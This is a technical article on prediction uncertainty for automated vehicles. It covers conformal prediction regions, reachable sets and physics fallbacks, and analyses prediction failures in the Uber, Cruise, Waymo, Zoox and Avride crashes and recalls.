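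*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives the general rule for the radius. For n calibration scenes and a coverage of 1 − α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A 95% region needs at least 19 scenes, because with only nine, k would be 10 and there would be no tenth error to use.

The rule assumes that the new scene and the calibration scenes are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. The guarantee also holds only on average over many similar trajectories, not for a particular scene (*Predictive Semantic Safety*, 2026).

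*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tested the method with a CV model on 49,787 nuScenes trajectories. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the region meant to contain 90% of vehicles six seconds ahead had a radius of 24 m. When the calibration trajectories all went straight, the radius was 20.3 m, and the region contained only 67% of the vehicles that turned. Enlarging the radius to about 31 m restored the coverage, but the researchers had to specify in advance how much the errors might grow.

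A mismatch between calibration and test data can also make prediction regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a learned predictor on vehicles below 5 m/s and tested it on faster ones, whose paths were straighter. Regions meant to contain 90% of the true positions contained 99.8%. Calibrating on the fast vehicles and testing on the slow ones would probably have made the regions too small.

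Coverage also depends on which scenes happen to be chosen for calibration. In 1,000 repetitions of the CV test, the average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets produced a region with at least 90% coverage. Increasing the radius to about 26 m raised that share to almost 100%.

If a predictor has separate 90% regions for 12 future moments, the vehicle may fall outside at least one of them much more often than 10% of the time. Raising each region's coverage to 99.2% guarantees at least 90% coverage for the whole path, because the 12 chances of a miss then add up to at most 10%. Calibrating on a single score for each whole trajectory usually gives smaller regions.

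### Detecting trouble and falling back to physics

While the car drives, software can check the predictor by comparing each prediction with where the vehicle went a second or two later. If the predicted regions really have 90% coverage, 20 separate vehicles should produce about two misses, and six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. That many misses therefore suggests that the traffic or the sensors have changed. This check is too slow for a single sudden maneuver, since the warning comes after the prediction has failed.

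Other checks examine the input or the predictions immediately. One compares the predictions of separately trained networks, which often disagree about an unfamiliar scene. But agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

False alarms are another problem. Zhang and colleagues' detector, which looks for unusually variable acceleration, caught 88% of manipulated paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in 1,000 were manipulated, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for every correct one.

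When a check fails, the software can fall back to a physics-based prediction. This helps most when the network's input contains unfamiliar traffic or lacks a map, which a motion equation doesn't need. It helps less with noisy tracking, which affects both kinds of predictor. The fallback also shortens the usable prediction horizon, so the ego vehicle has to slow down. If predictions are reliable for only two seconds, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² has to stay below 8 m/s (29 km/h) to stop within that time.

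An alternative is to limit what the network can output. The racing predictor of Karle and colleagues forms each path by mixing four curves: the two edges of the track, its centerline and a precomputed racing line. The predicted path is therefore smooth and stays on the track even if the input is faulty, but the path or the speed can still be wrong.

### Everything a car could physically do

A *reachable set* contains every position a vehicle could physically reach, so computing it requires no prediction of what the driver will do. If a car can accelerate at up to *a* in any direction, the set after *t* seconds lies within a circle of radius ½·*a*·*t*² around the constant-velocity prediction. The table applies this bound to a car travelling at 15 m/s with an acceleration limit of 8 m/s². The last column assumes the car stays in its lane, brakes at up to 8 m/s² and speeds up at up to 3 m/s².

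| Time ahead | Radius of the circle | Possible distance ahead in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 11 to 16.5 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 14 to 36 m |
| 3 s | 36 m | 14 to 59 m |
| 5 s | 100 m | 14 to 113 m |

At six seconds the radius is 144 m, six times that of the 90% region for the CV model on nuScenes.

A planner that had to avoid the whole of such a large set would have almost no room to drive, and could never drive past an oncoming car on a two-lane road. A car in the middle of its lane has about 0.85 m to spare on each side, and a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² uses that up in less than half a second. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are 100 m apart, both at 15 m/s, they meet after 3.3 s, long after the oncoming car's reachable set has spread across the ego vehicle's lane.

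Karle and colleagues describe shrinking reachable sets on ordinary roads by including only the motions that traffic rules allow. This made the sets small enough for checking plans on a real vehicle. However, the restricted sets don't cover drivers who break the rules, such as an oncoming driver who drifts across the center line. For racing, Karle and colleagues consider reachable sets too conservative over five seconds, because race cars can accelerate and turn so hard and few rules limit their motion.

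Reachable sets are most practical over the first second or two, as a check that the ego vehicle can still stop safely. Beyond that, a learned predictor can guide the choice of path. The check depends on the tracking software, since a speed error of 0.4 m/s shifts the set by 0.8 m after two seconds, and a vehicle the sensors miss has no set.

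## Prediction failures on public roads and the safety case for learned predictors

Official reports on crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix describe how automated vehicles mispredicted the movements of road users they had already detected. In all three cases, a straight-line projection of the measured positions would probably have been more accurate than the software's prediction.

### Tempe, 2018: a track that kept restarting

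On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. It was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport crashes, reconstructed what the software predicted after it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead.

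| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
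| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted a path from an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class. It discarded those positions each time the class changed. A single position gives no speed, so the software usually treated the woman as stationary until it had tracked her for a moment under the new label. It then predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the measured velocity of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

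The positions in the NTSB's report imply that she was walking at about 1.7 m/s. At 3.9 seconds before impact, a constant-velocity model using that speed would have predicted that she would be in the SUV's lane when it arrived. Within the software's limits on braking (7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second), the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. It had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, nearly two seconds after the model could have made that prediction.

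Other failures made the crash worse. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. It then began only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone streaming a television show.

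Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Better tracking would have helped most. A more detailed motion equation would have been useless without a speed estimate to project forward. A learned predictor would have received the same broken tracks, although it might have learned, from recordings, that people cross there.

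### San Francisco, 2023: the hidden front of a bus

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car detected both sections, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, as The Robot Report notes.

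If the software assumed that the hidden front section held its speed while the bus braked at 2 m/s², then after three seconds it would place that section 9 m ahead of its true position, which the joint makes impossible. The rear section was still visible, so projecting its motion from its own measured speed would have shown the distance closing. A better motion equation could also have helped by letting the software infer from the slowing rear that the front was slowing too. A learned predictor might have made the same mistake if it relied on the estimated position of the front.

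The fault came from a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles by March 25. It said in its filing that the update would prevent a recurrence but did not explain how.

### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup facing the wrong way

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane, with the pickup angled partly into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that next lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying riders, and nobody was injured.

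Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives the cause as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes the error to the persistent mismatch between the two vehicles' orientations. Neither account gives the path the software predicted.

Models that move a vehicle along its heading, such as CTRV and the bicycle model, can go wrong when a vehicle's orientation doesn't match its motion. If a towed pickup travels at 10 m/s with its body 15° out of line, these models would place it 7.8 m too far to the side after three seconds. A constant-velocity model with fixed axes has no heading, so it would predict that the pickup continues straight on. A learned predictor would help if it had seen similar tows in training or gave more weight to measured movement than to orientation. Waymo's account gives no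 sign that the car lost track of the pickup, so better tracking would probably have made little difference.

Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024. It did not publish the details of the change.

### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

A Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, after wrongly predicting the car's motion. The car had crept out of a driveway, and the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue into the lane, but the car stopped (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives an "inaccurately confident prediction" as the cause. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by April 17.

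A constant-velocity model would also have predicted that the creeping car would keep moving. The better remedy here is a predictor that assigns realistic probabilities to both "pulls out" and "stops", with a planner that prepares for both. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 40 m from 40 mph but only 22 m from 30 mph, so the faster vehicle has to decide whether to brake before the other driver has decided whether to pull out.

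Wrongly predicting a collision can also cause one. In a chronology for another recall, Zoox describes two crashes in April 2024 in which a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard and a motorcycle hit it from behind. In one of them, the software had wrongly predicted a collision as the motorcycle passed between lanes.

Other cases are harder to classify. In May 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 16 crashes of Avride vehicles in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes vehicles that changed lanes into other cars or failed to slow for cars entering their lane. Poor prediction could cause both errors, but so could a planner that accepts gaps that are too small. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) cites inaccurate sideways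 maneuvers made "with high confidence" as the cause and doesn't mention predictions of other vehicles. The recall remedy restricted lane changes.

Several recent recalls concern other parts of the system:

- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) involves losing track of a person close to the vehicle.
- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) involves failing to detect heavy smoke.
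- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* followed an encounter with a flooded road.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving into freeway construction zones.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA, so the software had little or no earlier motion from which to predict the child's path. The NTSB is also investigating and has not determined the cause.

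### Why emergency braking can rely on simple projection

Automatic emergency braking typically uses the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 50 km/h that is 14 m from a stationary car has a time to collision of one second. To stop before hitting a stationary car, a car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a has to start braking while the time to collision is at least v/(2a), which is about 0.9 s at 50 km/h and 8 m/s².

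Over one second, an unexpected acceleration of 1 m/s² moves the other car only half a meter from its projected position. Waiting until the last second or so also reduces false alarms, because most conflicts resolve before then. If an oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s around a bend with a radius of 200 m, a straight-line projection is off by 0.6 m after one second and 5 m after three, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. A system that braked whenever a three-second projection showed a collision would often brake for ordinary oncoming traffic.

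A vehicle that relies on simple projection can still react late to a braking car. If the ego vehicle follows 20 m behind another car at the same speed, the projected time to collision is infinite. Suppose the car in front then brakes at 6 m/s². One second later, the gap is 17 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s, which gives a projected time to collision of 2.8 s. If the car in front keeps braking and the ego vehicle does not, they will collide in 1.6 s. Including the measured deceleration in the projection corrects the error.

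Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, later recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Merging and unprotected left turns require predictions further ahead because the ego vehicle can't safely postpone the decision. If it detects a conflict halfway through a left turn, braking may leave it stopped in front of the oncoming car. Suppose it needs five seconds to merge into a 30 m gap. If the driver behind the gap accelerates at 1 m/s² and the driver in front slows at the same rate, the gap shrinks by 25 m in that time, but a constant-velocity model predicts no change.

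### How learned predictors could improve safety

The main safety argument is that anticipating a conflict earlier allows gentler braking. If a car 60 m ahead is about to block the lane and the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, braking 1.5 seconds later doubles the deceleration needed to stop in time, from 3.3 to 6.7 m/s². The gentler stop also gives a following driver more time to react.

A learned predictor could also prevent false alarms, because a network that uses a map can predict that an oncoming car will follow a bend before it starts turning. Better predictions of other drivers' choices could let the ego vehicle take a safe gap instead of hesitating.

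Learned predictors are clearly more accurate than physics-based models on recorded vehicle motion, but this does not establish a safety benefit. In simulated driving, the benefit depended on the planner, the traffic and the time available for computation.

### Opacity, rare cases and verification

One objection to learned predictors is that engineers can't easily explain their mistakes. In Tempe, investigators traced the bad predictions to an explicit rule that discarded past positions. A network's logs would show which futures it assigned high probability, but there might be no comparable rule to find and correct. Conventional software can be just as opaque to the public, though, when a company describes the fault in one sentence and doesn't publish the fix.

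Rare cases are another concern, because a network may have few examples to learn from, and vehicles running the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Waymo called the way the pickup was being towed exceptionally rare, but two of its cars hit that pickup within minutes of each other.

Before the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally seen people cross away from crosswalks. Engineers had still left this behavior out of the software's list of goals for pedestrians. Training on recorded traffic could make such an omission less likely, provided that the recordings contain enough of these crossings and the tracks are intact.

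Verification is the hardest problem, because engineers have to test a network on examples. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters of a given kind takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Simulation can supply that many, but the result is less reliable if the simulated drivers don't behave like real ones.

An update also requires new tests, because retraining to fix one case can change predictions in others. Even a fix that a company considers complete may need further checking. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's robotaxis still passed stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). That recall was not about predicting other vehicles, but updates to a predictor may need the same checking.

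A separate emergency braking system reduces the consequences of a wrong prediction. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the Volvo's system switched on and changed the frequency of its own radars to prevent interference. Such a system doesn't prevent the car from committing to a bad merge or turn, but it can make the resulting collision less severe.

### What fleet crash statistics can show

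In February 2024, after more than 10 million driverless miles, Waymo reported significantly lower rates of police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers had in the same cities. The comparison comes from Waymo's own research and covers a much smaller fleet than today's. The 2024 recall involved 444 vehicles, while NHTSA estimated in January 2026 that 3,067 vehicles had the same generation of Waymo's driving system.

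Even a large difference in crash rates between automated vehicles and human drivers would not show how much the predictor contributed. An automated vehicle has sensors facing in every direction, doesn't drive drunk and may drive more cautiously than a person. It may also drive on different routes and in different conditions. Crash counts alone are even less informative than rates, and the 16 crashes in Avride's fleet of about 200 vehicles don't give a rate without the distance driven.

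Isolating the predictor's effect on safety would require otherwise identical vehicles to use different predictors on comparable routes. If the baseline were one injury crash per million miles, each predictor would need about 1.5 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent, so a comparison based on them could take less driving, but they are less direct measures of safety.

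### What rules ask of prediction

Safety rules mostly specify what a vehicle must do, not how accurately it must predict. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving. Its voluntary guidance covered detecting and responding to objects and events but gave developers little detail on how to do this.

NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, but it tests whether the vehicle avoids a collision, not whether its predictions are accurate several seconds ahead. Similarly, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in, under specified conditions, if the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in meters per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is about 1.2 seconds.

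In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, which can investigate whether the software has a safety defect. The Cruise, Waymo and Zoox recalls show that this process can cover inaccurate predictions, but each company filed its recall only after a collision and after it had updated the software.
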